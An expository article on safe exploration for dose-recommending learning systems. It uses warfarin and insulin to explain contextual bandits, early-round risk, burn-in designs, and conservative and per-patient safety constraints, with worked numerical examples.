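# Safe exploration in learning systems that recommend drug doses

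## Dose recommendation as a learning problem

Dose recommendation is the task of choosing how much of a drug a particular patient should take. Doctors choose a starting dose from habit, printed tables and formulas, then adjust it once they see how the patient responds. A learning system proposes a dose, records the outcome and uses that record to propose the next one. But nobody knows what an unfamiliar dose does until a patient takes it. Safe exploration is the branch of machine learning that studies how to learn the effects of new doses while keeping the probability of harm below a stated limit.

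More than 1.5 million people a year visit US emergency departments because of harm from medicines. The CDC (2024) attributes about 21% of these visits to blood thinners and 14% to diabetes drugs such as insulin. Not all of this harm comes from wrong doses, but both kinds of drug leave little room for dosing errors.

### Two drugs without a standard dose

Warfarin is a blood thinner. Doctors track its effect with the international normalised ratio (INR), a standardised clotting time that is near 1 in a healthy person. Treatment most often aims for an INR between 2 and 3, according to Medical Genetics Summaries' *Warfarin Therapy and VKORC1 and CYP Genotype*. The patient may bleed if the INR is above the target range and may develop clots if it is below.

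The warfarin dose that patients need varies a great deal. The US prescribing label, as printed in Bryant Ranch Prepack's *WARFARIN SODIUM tablets* (2023), gives 2 to 10 mg a day as the typical long-term range. It also lists expected doses by variants of two genes, one for the enzyme that warfarin blocks and one for the enzyme that breaks warfarin down. The lowest expected dose is 0.5 to 2 mg a day, and the highest is 5 to 7 mg. Age, body size, diet and other medicines also affect the dose.

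A warfarin dose of 5 mg a day, or 35 mg a week, is close to the average but fits nearly half of patients poorly. Among the 4,798 patients in *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms*, the mean dose was 32 mg a week, with a standard deviation of 17 mg. *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009), a study by an international consortium, found that 46.2% of patients needed either 21 mg a week or less, or 49 mg or more. Newer blood thinners are displacing warfarin, as *The evolving landscape of pharmacogenomics* notes, but it remains a convenient test case because a large public dataset records the dose on which each patient eventually settled.

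People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, so they inject a dose before eating, and the right dose has to be worked out again at every meal. Blood glucose should then stay between 70 and 180 mg/dl. A level above that range is called hyperglycaemia, and a level below it hypoglycaemia. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* describes hypoglycaemia as the main obstacle to good control, because the insulin that corrects a high reading can lower glucose too far. The American Diabetes Association classifies readings below 54 mg/dl as level 2 hypoglycaemia, according to *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results*.

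Many patients use an insulin dose calculator, a short equation based on the carbohydrates in the meal, the current glucose and a few personal settings. The dose it gives is often wrong. *ESCADA* (Demirel, Celik and Tekin, 2021), a paper that presents a dosing algorithm and tests it on simulated patients, puts correction doses at 9% of patients' daily insulin and attributes them to the calculator.

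### The contextual bandit

The standard model for this kind of learning is the contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, where a player has to spend money on every pull to find out which of several levers pays best.

Take insulin. In round $n$ the learner sees the context $x_n$, perhaps a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate and a glucose of 130 mg/dl beforehand. It picks a dose $d_n$, say 5 units. Two and a half hours later a reading arrives:

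$$y_n = f(x_n, d_n) + \varepsilon_n$$

Here $f$ is the unknown function that links context and dose to the average outcome, and $\varepsilon_n$ is random variation. The learner adds the reading to its data, revises its estimate of $f$, and waits for the next meal. It never observes what 4 or 6 units would have done. A bandit explores because its data lack these outcomes, whereas a program trained on examples labeled with the right answer has no such gap. Exploration means choosing a dose partly to learn from its outcome.

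Each round can be one patient's next meal or a new patient's treatment. Varatharajah and Berry (2022), in *A Contextual-Bandit-Based Approach for Informed Decision-Making in Clinical Trials*, treated each patient as a round and replayed a stroke trial with 19,435 patients as if they had arrived one at a time. The actions were four combinations of aspirin and heparin, and the only context was whether the patient had atrial fibrillation. They report that the bandit improved the share of patients on the most suitable treatment by 72.63% over random assignment, compared with 64.34% for a version that ignored the context. These gains are simulated and rely on estimated success rates, because the trial recorded only one outcome per patient.

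A bandit model assumes that today's dose has no influence on tomorrow's context. Full reinforcement learning drops this assumption, so an action can change the patient's later state and the learner has to plan for the consequences. Warfarin, for example, has two forms with half-lives of about 32 and 43 hours, according to *Warfarin-Induced Developmental Toxicity*, so roughly 60% of the shorter-lived form is still in the body a day after a tablet. Choosing a starting dose for each new patient fits the bandit model, but adjusting one patient's dose every day fits it badly or not at all. Mealtime insulin falls somewhere between. The glucose reading before the meal partly reflects earlier doses, but a bandit doesn't plan for how the current dose will affect later readings.

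### Regret

To compare two learners one needs a score, and the usual one is regret, the total shortfall of the doses given against the best allowed dose for each patient. Write $v(x,d)$ for the expected value of dose $d$ in context $x$, and $d_n^*$ for the best allowed dose in round $n$. Then after $N$ rounds

$$R_N = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ v(x_n, d_n^*) - v(x_n, d_n) \right]$$

Demirel and colleagues want glucose near a target $T$ of 112.5 mg/dl, and they assume that some dose hits the target exactly in every context. The value of a dose is then minus its distance from the target, the best dose has a value of zero, and the formula shrinks to

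$$R_N = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| f(x_n, d_n) - T \right|$$

Suppose three patients get doses that bring their expected glucose to 130, 100 and 190 mg/dl. The shortfalls are 17.5, 12.5 and 77.5, and the regret is 107.5. If the third patient's expected glucose is 65 instead of 190, that shortfall is only 47.5 and the regret drops to 77.5, even though the patient now has hypoglycaemia rather than mildly high glucose. Low regret doesn't prove that the doses are safe, so safety has to be a separate limit.

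### Two aims

What counts as the best dose depends on the drug, and the research literature splits along this line.

One aim in recommending doses is to maximize benefit while keeping toxicity within a limit. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) model this with two outcomes per round, a benefit and a toxicity, which both rise with the dose. Ignoring random variation, suppose the full dose would give a patient 10 points of benefit and 5 of toxicity, and the limit is 3. The patient can then have 60% of the full effect, for a benefit of 6. A second patient with impaired kidneys, whose toxicity at the full dose would be 10, can have only 30%. In this model, if the drug helps at all, the best allowed dose is the one whose toxicity reaches the limit, unless even the full dose stays below it. A learner therefore has to choose doses with toxicity close to the limit to keep regret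 low.

The other aim is target-range dosing. Insulin and warfarin require it because too little harms the patient as well as too much. The best dose keeps the patient's response between two limits, $T_{\min}$ and $T_{\max}$, which are 70 and 180 mg/dl for blood glucose. This gives the learner more room for error near the target, but it can now breach either limit.

### Estimates, and rules for choosing

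A confidence interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, over many repetitions of the same procedure. Suppose 16 similar patients take the same warfarin dose and their INR averages 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The uncertainty of the average is 0.8 divided by the square root of 16, or 0.2, and the usual 95% interval extends about twice that to either side, from 2.2 to 3.0. With 64 patients, it would narrow to 2.4 to 2.8. This interval is only for the average. The next patient could easily have an INR anywhere between 1.0 and 4.2, and collecting more data would not narrow that range.

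The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the action with the highest plausible value. If dose A has worked in 60 of 100 patients and dose B in 5 of 10, approximate 95% intervals for their success rates run from 50% to 70% for A and from 19% to 81% for B. A cautious doctor would choose A, but the UCB rule chooses B because its upper limit is higher. If B is worse, its interval will narrow as results come in until its upper limit falls below A's, and the rule will go back to A.

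Thompson sampling gets a similar effect through random draws. It keeps a probability distribution for each dose's success rate, draws one rate at random from each distribution, and picks the dose with the higher draw. The version that Varatharajah and Berry describe starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After the results above, B's draw would beat A's about one time in four, so roughly a quarter of the next patients would get B. As the distributions narrow, the method picks the weaker dose less often.

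Both rules, in this form, maximise the outcome, whereas glucose should be kept near a target. Thompson sampling is easy to adapt. The system draws a plausible response curve and recommends the dose that the curve puts nearest the target. UCB is harder to adapt. It can maximise a score based on the distance from the target, but Demirel and colleagues found that the choice of score made a large difference. When they ran one UCB algorithm on simulated patients with three different scores, glucose fell below 70 mg/dl after 26%, 29% and 6% of the doses. Their own rule considers only the doses whose confidence interval contains the target, and picks the one whose estimate is nearest to it. With this rule the figure was 0.1%, even with no safety mechanism attached.

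### Linear models and Gaussian processes

The methods so far keep a separate tally for each dose, which stops working once patients differ in many ways. Varatharajah and Berry keep a separate bandit for every context. This works when the context is a single yes-or-no fact about the patient, but ten such facts would require 1,024 bandits, most of them with hardly any patients. The system therefore needs a model that applies what it learns from one patient's outcome to other patients.

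A linear model assumes that each fact about the patient shifts the prediction by a fixed amount, whatever the other facts are. In warfarin formulas, each shift is a fixed percentage. In *Use of pharmacogenetic and clinical factors to predict the therapeutic dose*, which drew on 1,015 patients, the required dose fell by 7% per decade of age, by 28% for each copy of one gene variant, and by 22% in patients who also took the heart drug amiodarone. If a reference patient needs 5 mg a day, someone twenty years older, with one copy of the variant and on amiodarone, needs about 5 × 0.93² × 0.72 × 0.78, or 2.4 mg. An equation with clinical facts alone explained only 17–22% of the variation in dose. The full equation, which included genes, explained 53–54% and left nearly half unexplained.

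A linear bandit estimates such weights as it goes along, and its confidence interval is wide for a patient unlike those it has seen. Xiao (2019), in *Online Learning to Estimate Warfarin Dose with Contextual Linear Bandits*, combined a linear model with the UCB rule and tested it on the records of 4,386 patients. The actions were a low, medium or high dose, and each wrong choice carried a one-point penalty. The bandit chose the wrong dose level for 35.25% of patients. Giving everyone the medium dose was wrong for 38.42%, or about 140 more patients. A standard clinical formula, fitted in advance by experts, did slightly better than the bandit, at 34.72%.

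Those figures don't show how serious the errors were, though. The basic version of Xiao's scoring deducts one point for giving a high dose to a patient who needs a low one, the same as for giving a medium dose. Xiao saw the problem and also tried deducting two points for the larger error, which helped a little. But neither version prevented the algorithm from trying the high dose on such a patient.

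A Gaussian process is more flexible about the shape of the dose-response curve. It assumes only that similar doses in similar contexts have similar outcomes, and a formula known as the kernel specifies how similar. Suppose that before any data the estimate for a certain meal is 140 mg/dl at every dose, give or take 30 (one standard deviation), and that a single reading has a random error of 10. The patient takes 4 units and the reading is 170. At 4 units the estimate moves to 167, give or take about 9. If the kernel gives 5 units a correlation of 0.8 with 4 units, the estimate there becomes

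$$140 + \frac{0.8 \times 30^2}{30^2 + 10^2} \times (170 - 140) \approx 162$$

give or take 20. At 8 units, with a correlation of 0.1, it is 143, give or take 30, which is almost where it started. One reading has taught the learner a good deal about neighbouring doses and next to nothing about distant ones. All of this depends on the kernel, and a kernel that assumes too much similarity will produce intervals that are too narrow.

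With either model, UCB and Thompson sampling will sometimes give a patient a dose because there is little data on it, which is how they learn. In the example above, the UCB rule gave the next patient dose B after only ten earlier cases, five of them failures. This does little harm on a website that recommends news articles, but with warfarin it may cause a bleed. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, when almost every interval is wide. Safe algorithms therefore choose only from a safe set, the doses that the learner may currently give to a patient with that context, and enlarge the set as outcomes arrive.

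## Why the first recommendations carry the most risk

The early rounds are dangerous because the system is exploring doses while its estimates of their effects are still very uncertain. Delayed outcomes increase the danger, because the system may repeat a bad dose many times before the first result comes back.

### Small samples

Suppose glucose after a certain insulin dose varies around its average with a standard deviation of 20 mg/dl. After $n$ readings, the 95% interval for the average extends this far to either side of the estimate:

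$$1.96 \times \frac{20}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The margin of error for the average glucose level is about 39 mg/dl after one reading, 20 after four and 10 after sixteen. If the estimate is 100 mg/dl after one reading, the true average could be as low as 61, which would mean the dose typically causes hypoglycaemia. With the same estimate after four readings, the lower limit is 80. The second, third and fourth readings narrow the interval more than the next twelve combined.

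Uncommon harms take longer to show up. If a warfarin dose causes bleeding in one patient in ten, there is a 59% chance that none of the first five patients will bleed, so seeing no bleeding in five patients is weak evidence that the dose is safe.

The more facts a model uses about each patient, the longer this phase lasts. A linear model that uses 93 facts and has separate weights for each of three doses has 279 weights to estimate, and 50 patients are too few to estimate them reliably. *Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates* (Bastani and Bayati, 2019) warns that many bandit algorithms may in effect choose at random for their first patients. The number of patients treated this way grows in proportion to the number of facts.

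### Rules that favour the unknown

The UCB rule actively steers patients towards doses with wide intervals. The warfarin bandit that Xiao tested gives each dose $d$ a score, and picks the dose with the highest:

$$x^\top \hat\theta_d + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_d^{-1} x}$$

The first term is the estimated value of the dose for a patient with facts $x$. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, and the setting $\alpha$ controls its size. The matrix $A_d$ grows with every patient who takes dose $d$, which shrinks the bonus for that dose. At the start, all the estimates are zero and the bonus is the same for every dose, so the scores are tied and the algorithm picks the first patient's dose arbitrarily, with no medical basis.

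The next few patients can fare worse. Suppose four identical patients arrive, and the first happens to get the right dose level. Xiao's scoring gives 0 for a right level and −1 for a wrong one, so the estimate for that level stays at 0, but its bonus falls. If the squares of the patient's facts add up to 4, the bonus falls from $2\alpha$ to about $0.9\alpha$, while the other two levels still score $2\alpha$. The second and third patients therefore get the two wrong levels, one each, and only the fourth gets the right level again.

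Thompson sampling has no bonus for uncertainty, but it chooses almost at random when it has no data. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Kanrar, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for clinical trials. With a placebo, five doses and a starting distribution that favours none of them, each option has a one-in-six chance of being chosen, so the highest dose is as likely as the placebo.

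Kanrar and colleagues' design runs one Thompson sampler for benefit and another for safety, and adds the two results with fixed weights. This helps once there are safety data, but there are none when the first participant arrives. The design doesn't use the samplers at the start, and instead assigns the first participants to the options at random with equal probabilities. It is intended mainly for phase IIb trials, which compare several doses of a drug after smaller trials have provided some safety data, and this makes a random start easier to defend.

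### Trying every dose first

An opening phase of this kind is a burn-in. It gives the model some data on every dose, including the dangerous ones.

*Contextual Constrained Learning for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2020) presents C3T-Budget, an algorithm that runs a separate burn-in for each group of patients. The first patient in a group gets the lowest dose, the second gets the next one up, and so on to the highest. The algorithm completes this sequence even if patients have toxic reactions, and only afterward uses its model to select doses.

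Suppose there are six doses, the top three are unsafe, and there are four patient groups. The burn-in then takes 24 patients, and 3 × 4 = 12 of them get an unsafe dose before the model chooses any doses for their group. Lee and colleagues call a dose unsafe if its probability of a toxic reaction exceeds a threshold, so not all twelve would be harmed. If the three unsafe doses cause reactions in 40%, 50% and 60% of patients, the expected number of reactions is six.

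C3T-Budget's safety constraint applies to each group's average toxicity over the trial. Safe doses later on can offset unsafe ones at the start, so the constraint doesn't necessarily protect the first patients.

In *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants* (2024), Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues object that methods with an unsafe burn-in "cannot be used in practice". They name C3T-Budget and SEEDA, the algorithm from *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (2020). They argue that participants' safety comes first because a dose-finding trial studies a drug whose harms are still largely unknown. They also note that most early-phase trials have fewer than 100 participants. A burn-in of 24 would include about a quarter or more of the participants in such a trial.

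This objection seems right for a new drug. It is weaker when every dose is already in ordinary use and the open question is which patients should get which dose. Doctors prescribe low, medium and high doses of warfarin every day, for example. But a burn-in would still give some patients a high dose without regard to their age, genes or other medicines.

### Replaying the warfarin records

Researchers can count a bandit's early mistakes on the public warfarin dataset because it includes each patient's eventual dose. They run the bandit through the records one patient at a time and reveal only whether each choice was right. Bastani and Bayati did this with 5,528 patients and 93 facts about each. The bandit chose a low, medium or high dose for each patient. The right choice was low (under 3 mg a day) for 33% of patients, medium for 54% and high (over 7 mg a day) for 13%. Bastani and Bayati compared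 the bandit with doctors' usual practice, represented as a medium starting dose for everyone, and repeated the test with the patients in ten random orders.

For roughly the first 200 patients, the fixed medium dose did better on average than all four bandits. The fixed dose was wrong for 46% of patients, so the bandits' early error rate was higher than that. Choosing doses at random, the extreme case, would be wrong for 67%. It would also give about 15% of patients a low dose when they needed a high one, or the reverse, which the fixed dose never does.

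The best of the four, the LASSO Bandit, overtook the fixed dose after about 200 patients. It uses a statistical method that sets most of the weights to zero, so it starts with a simple model and adds variables as data accumulate. After 5,000 patients, its dose was two levels off for only 0.7% of them. A bandit based on ordinary regression needed more than 1,500 patients to match the fixed dose, and two UCB algorithms still did worse than the fixed dose at the end.

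The LASSO Bandit still experiments on patients. Its schedule forces it to try each dose at set times, and Bastani and Bayati concede that this may be unethical in medicine.

*Online Learning and Decision-Making under Generalized Linear Model with High-Dimensional Data* (2018) reports a replay of the same dataset with much lower break-even points. A new algorithm, the G-MCP-Bandit, overtook the fixed dose after 40 patients, the LASSO Bandit after 90, one of the two UCB algorithms after 180, and the ordinary-regression bandit after 220. The fixed dose wins at first in both replays, but they differ in how long its lead lasts and even in which bandits learn faster. Differences in the algorithms' settings may explain this. Either way, a hospital couldn't rely on a figure such as "200 patients", because it describes one experiment.

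The measured risk also depends on how researchers group the doses. Li, Yang and Narisetty (2020), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm for High-Dimensional Contextual Linear Bandit*, thought the three levels too unequal and divided the patients into four groups of nearly equal size. The best fixed dose was then wrong for 72.1% of patients, compared with 75% for a random choice among the four levels. By this measure, the first patients are hardly worse off if a bandit picks their dose than if they all get the best fixed dose, although the drug and the patients are the same as before.

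All of these replays count wrong starting doses, not bleeds or strokes. Doctors adjust the dose over the following weeks, so many of the errors would do no lasting harm. *Optimizing Warfarin Dosing Using Contextual Bandit* (2024) uses offline learning, in which a program learns a dosing rule from existing records before it advises anyone. This removes much of the early risk for an old drug with good records, but a new drug has no such records.

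### Waiting for outcomes

The online replays also reveal each result before the next patient arrives, but real outcomes take longer. Suppose a clinic starts two patients a day on warfarin and needs three weeks to find out whether a starting dose was right. It will have started 42 patients before it knows the result for the first. A UCB rule makes the same choice for identical patients until new data come in, so if its first choice is bad, every similar patient in those three weeks gets the same bad dose.

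Delay harms learning less over the long run. In *Provably Efficient High-Dimensional Bandit Learning with Batched Feedbacks* (2023), an algorithm that received the warfarin results in 50 batches made almost as few errors as the LASSO Bandit, which received them after every patient. But this comparison covers thousands of patients, and everyone in the first batch still gets a dose before the algorithm has any results.

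Two drug trials show how serious the risk can be. Applied Clinical Trials recounts that six volunteers suffered multi-organ failure in 2006 in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Staff had dosed them in quick succession, so the first reactions came too late to protect the others. In January 2016 one volunteer died and five others went to hospital after repeated doses of BIA 10-2474 in a French trial that the research company Biotrial was running for the drugmaker Bial.

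The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a guideline in 2007 in response to the first disaster and revised it after the second. The 2007 version focused on trials in which each volunteer takes a single dose, according to an EMA statement quoted by Applied Clinical Trials, while newer trials often combined several stages in one plan.

EMA's revised *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* recommends that one person in each group take the drug first. In a trial with a placebo, a second person can take the placebo at the same time. The staff then watch for reactions and review the data before they dose anyone else in the group. The length of the wait depends on how the drug behaves in the body and how much is still unknown about it. The staff must treat each group and review its safety data before they dose the next. In healthy volunteers, dosing should stop after a single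 serious reaction to the drug.

If a drug harms everyone who takes it, giving it to one volunteer before the other five in a group means that one person is harmed instead of six. This precaution works much less well against rarer reactions. If the drug harms one person in ten, the first volunteer will be fine nine times out of ten, and the staff will then dose the other five.

A dosing program could follow the same rule by giving an unfamiliar dose to one patient and withholding it from others until that patient's outcome is known. This would slow learning, especially in a program that serves many hospitals.

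### When the danger comes later

A learning system can have plenty of data overall but almost none on patients like the one who needs a dose, so the patients in most danger aren't always the first ones to receive a recommendation.

The square-root term in the UCB score shows this in a model with only two entries for each patient: a constant 1, and a second entry that is 1 if the patient takes the heart drug amiodarone and 0 otherwise. Before any data, the term is 1.00 for a patient who doesn't take amiodarone and 1.41 for one who does. After 100 patients, none of them on amiodarone, have taken a certain warfarin dose, the term for that dose is 0.10 for another patient like them but still 1.00 for the first patient on amiodarone. The dose's effect on that patient is about as uncertain as it was for the first of the 100.

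A separate burn-in for each group also spreads the risk over a longer period. If one group makes up 5% of patients and there are six doses to try, its sixth member will on average be the 120th patient in the trial. By then the model may have long been choosing doses for the larger groups. Chien and colleagues note that early trials tend to under-represent women and some ethnic groups, so the risky phase can last longest for these patients.

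The warfarin replay showed a similar weakness. Bastani and Bayati report that after 5,000 patients, the LASSO Bandit chose the right dose level for 83% of those who needed a medium dose but only 7% of those who needed a high one. Patients who need a high dose are the smallest group, so scarce data may partly explain the difference.

Another exception is a learner that starts with a low dose. SAFE-T, Chien and colleagues' algorithm, gives its first participants the lowest dose and, in each group, never goes more than one step above the doses already tried there. If the lowest dose is safe, the first recommendation is the least dangerous, and the risk lies in each increase. Suppose four doses cause toxic reactions in 1%, 2%, 5% and 25% of patients. The first two increases add little risk, but the third multiplies it by five. Results at the lower doses would give little warning of such a jump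 unless the model assumed the right shape for the dose-toxicity curve. The EMA also says in its guideline that dosing one person first may become appropriate late in a trial, for instance where the response rises steeply with the dose.

Starting low also means that the first patients may get too little of the drug to do them any good. In the model of Dragazis and Pacchiano, the first dose has to be safe for the most sensitive patient that their assumptions allow. The patient described earlier could safely have 60% of the full effect under a toxicity limit of 3, for a benefit of 6. If the learner has only an upper bound of 20 on any patient's toxicity at the full dose, it can give this patient only 15% of the full effect. The benefit is then 1.5, a quarter of what the patient could safely have had.

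According to EMA's guideline, a starting dose far below the expected effective one may be inappropriate for patients in some cases. Too low a starting dose of warfarin, for example, can lead to a stroke. A patient who needs a blood thinner isn't safe without one, but Dragazis and Pacchiano's model treats a zero dose as always safe because it can't cause toxicity. In this model, a zero dose also gives the learner no information.

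## What the constraint requires and which doses are safe at the start

Whether a dose counts as safe depends on the constraint, as the zero dose of warfarin shows. Some constraints protect the individual patient much better than others. Before it has any data, the algorithm also needs at least one dose that meets the constraint.

### What a constraint can demand

One option is to limit the expected toxicity of every recommendation. Write $h(x,d)$ for the average toxicity of dose $d$ in patients with context $x$, and $L$ for the limit. In every round $n$ the learner must then satisfy

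$$h(x_n, d_n) \le L$$

Suppose toxicity is measured by the INR and the limit is 3. A warfarin dose that gives similar patients an average INR of 2.8 meets the constraint. But if their INRs have a standard deviation of 0.8, about 40% of these patients will have an INR above 3.

The learner has to estimate $h$ from data, so its guarantee holds only with probability $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the risk that the data are misleading. The guarantee is much weaker if $\delta$ applies to each round separately than if it covers all rounds together. An algorithm with a 5% risk in each round could breach the limit in 50 of 1,000 rounds on average, while one with a 5% risk over all rounds has a 95% chance of never breaching it.

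A realised-outcome constraint applies to the toxicity $y_n$ that the patient actually has:

$$\Pr(y_n \le L) \ge 1 - \delta$$

This is much stricter. To keep 95% of INRs at or below 3, the average can be no higher than 3 − 1.645 × 0.8, or about 1.7, which is below the usual target range of 2 to 3. A doctor who insisted on this would undertreat most patients. Raising the limit to 4 would allow an average of 2.7. More data wouldn't change the allowed average much, since patients would still vary.

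Target-range dosing needs two limits:

$$T_{\min} \le f(x_n, d_n) \le T_{\max}$$

This version constrains the expected outcome, so an insulin dose with an expected glucose of 75 mg/dl would comply. Far fewer doses would comply if the same limits applied to the realised outcome. If glucose varies with a standard deviation of 20 mg/dl and the risk of crossing each limit must stay below 2.5%, the expected glucose has to lie between about 109 and 141 mg/dl, instead of between 70 and 180. With a standard deviation of 30, even the best possible dose, with an expected glucose of 125, would keep only 93% of readings in range, so no dose could reach 95%.

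Other constraints apply to a whole group of patients. A trial can put a budget on average toxicity, as C3T-Budget does for each group:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h(x_n, d_n) \le L$$

Suppose a trial has 30 patients and limits the average probability of a toxic reaction across them to 20%. The first six patients could get a dose that causes a toxic reaction in 60% of those who take it, provided the other 24 get one that does so in only 10%. The expected number of reactions is 3.6 + 2.4 = 6, which is 20% of 30, so the trial complies.

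The last kind compares the learner's total benefit with that of the baseline policy. If $b_i$ is the dose that the baseline policy would have given patient $i$, and $\alpha$ is the share of the benefit that the learner may lose, then after every round $n$

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(x_i, d_i) \ge (1-\alpha) \sum_{i=1}^{n} v(x_i, b_i)$$

This constraint has one practical attraction. Nobody has to decide what level of toxicity is acceptable, because current practice sets the standard.

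### Keeping most of the benefit of usual care

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced the baseline constraint with the example of a company that wants to test new web pages but must never fall more than 10% behind its usual revenue. In a clinic, usual care corresponds to the company's usual page, and the number of patients helped corresponds to its revenue.

Their algorithm keeps a running budget, equal to the left side of the baseline constraint minus the right side. Suppose usual care helps 70% of patients and the learner must do at least 90% as well, which means helping at least 63% on average. Each patient on usual care then adds 0.70 − 0.63 = 0.07 to the budget, while each patient given a useless dose subtracts 0.63.

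After 100 patients on usual care, the budget is 7.0. The learner can then give 11 patients in a row a dose that does nothing and still meet the constraint, because this uses 6.93 of the budget. Usual care would have helped about eight of those 11. The budget grows with the length of the record, so after 1,000 patients on usual care, the learner could give the useless dose to 111 in a row.

This behavior is intended. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same saving and spending as the way such methods make room for exploration. It suits a company, because revenue from one customer can make up for a loss on another, but good results in the previous hundred patients do nothing for a patient who goes without treatment.

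Wu and colleagues' main algorithm, Conservative UCB, spreads the risk over time instead of concentrating it. In each round it takes the ordinary UCB rule's choice and calculates what the budget would be if every action so far, including this one, were as bad as its confidence interval allows. If the result is zero or more, the algorithm takes the action, and otherwise it chooses usual care. An untried dose could be useless, so in the example the first nine patients get usual care and the tenth can get the new dose. If the dose is useless, the pattern repeats and 11 of the first 110 patients get it, the same number as before but no longer in a row.

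How soon the algorithm drops such a dose depends on its confidence intervals. With the simplest interval in *Conservative Bandits* and a 5% risk of error, a dose that never works remains a candidate until it has failed 63 times, which would take 630 patients at this rate. That interval allows for outcomes much noisier than yes or no. An interval designed for yes-or-no outcomes would rule out the dose after 11 failures.

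Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extended the method to patients who differ. Their algorithm, CLUCB, uses a linear model with unknown weights $\theta$ and keeps a set $C_n$ of all the weights that the data still make plausible. Let $\phi_i$ stand for the facts about patient $i$ and the dose that the patient gets. CLUCB gives the current patient the UCB dose only if

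$$\sum_{i \in B} v(x_i, b_i) + \min_{\theta \in C_n} \theta^\top \Big( \sum_{i \in U} \phi_i + \phi_n \Big) \ge (1-\alpha) \sum_{i=1}^{n} v(x_i, b_i)$$

Here $B$ is the set of earlier patients who got the baseline dose, and $U$ is the set who got a UCB dose. The check is pessimistic because the minimum uses the plausible weights that make the algorithm's own choices look worst.

Kazerouni and colleagues simulated CLUCB 1,000 times on problems with 100 actions, using the tenth-best action as the baseline. CLUCB never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds. An ordinary linear UCB algorithm broke it in many rounds, especially when $\alpha$ was small.

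Adding contexts weakens the constraint further, though. The sums run over all patients, so a learner can build up its budget on one group and use it on another. If the 100 patients on usual care have healthy kidneys and the next 11 have impaired kidneys, the learner can give all 11 the useless dose. A clinic could keep a separate budget for each group, but a small group's budget would then grow slowly.

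The constraint has two further gaps. First, it uses expected benefit, so it can be satisfied even when patients do badly. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) closes this gap by counting the rewards the learner actually receives, but it still adds them up over all rounds. Second, the constraint covers only the outcome the learner is trying to maximise, so a new dose that helps as many patients as usual care could satisfy it while causing twice as many bleeds. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019) adds limits on other outcomes, also relative to current practice, and applies them to video processing. A dosing system would need similar limits on side effects.

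### A limit for each patient

The obvious repair is to drop the sums, so that each patient's expected benefit must reach the required share:

$$v(x_n, d_n) \ge (1-\alpha)\, v(x_n, b_n)$$

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses this form. In the example, every patient must now get a dose with at least a 63% chance of helping, and a useless dose is not allowed no matter how many earlier patients have done well. The learner seems stuck, because it can't even once try a dose that might be useless.

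Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, get around this by mixing. They start from a baseline action with a known minimum benefit, and set the safety limit somewhat below that benefit. The learner then combines the baseline action with a small part of a random exploratory action $u_n$:

$$d_n = (1-\rho)\, b_n + \rho\, u_n$$

In a linear model, the benefit of a mixture is the weighted average of the two actions' benefits. If usual care helps 70% of patients and the exploratory action helps nobody, a mixture with $\rho = 0.1$ helps 0.9 × 70% = 63%, exactly the required share. The outcome still gives some information about the exploratory action, so the learner can gradually estimate its effect.

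The share $\rho$ has to be small enough for the worst case. Khezeli and Bitar calculate its upper limit by dividing the loss that the constraint permits by the largest difference in benefit that their assumptions allow between any two actions. In their simulation, the baseline has an expected benefit of 2.24 and the constraint requires at least 80% of that, so the permitted loss is 0.448. The largest possible difference is 2, so $\rho$ can be at most 0.224.

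The share shrinks if the exploratory action might do harm and not merely fail. Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, give a formula that covers this case. If the benefit of usual care is 0.7 for everyone, the permitted loss is 10% and the exploratory action could have a benefit as low as −1, then

$$\rho = \frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.7} \approx 0.04$$

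Only 4% of the mixture can then be exploratory, instead of 10%.

Khezeli and Bitar also compared their algorithm with CLUCB in 250 simulated runs. Their algorithm stayed above the limit in every round of every run. CLUCB fell below it early on because its constraint applies only to the running total. An algorithm that meets the per-patient limit in every round also meets the baseline constraint on the total. To be 90% sure of staying above the limit for the whole run, Khezeli and Bitar lowered the permitted risk of error from about 6% in the first round to 1.5% in the second and 0.06% in the tenth.

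Khezeli and Bitar consider combinations of several treatments, but the idea also applies to a single drug with a continuous dose. Mixing 5 units of insulin with a small part of a larger dose means giving slightly more than 5 units. Suppose the usual 5 units bring a patient's expected glucose to 110 mg/dl after a certain meal, and the lower limit is 70, which leaves a margin of 40 mg/dl. If one extra unit lowers glucose by at most 50 mg/dl, the learner can safely raise the dose by 0.8 units, to 5.8.

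This calculation holds only if the figure of 50 is right. If an extra unit lowers this patient's glucose by 80 mg/dl instead, 5.8 units bring the expected glucose down to 46, which is level 2 hypoglycaemia. For another patient, whose usual dose already leads to 75 mg/dl, the margin is 5 mg/dl and the permitted increase is 0.1 units, a smaller step than ordinary insulin pens can deliver.

Mixing also requires a dose between the usual one and the new one. The warfarin bandits that choose between a low, a medium and a high dose cannot mix doses unless their designers divide the scale more finely. A clinic cannot get the same protection by giving the new dose in full to a randomly chosen 10% of patients. Each patient would have a 63% chance of benefit before the random assignment, but those assigned the useless dose would have none.

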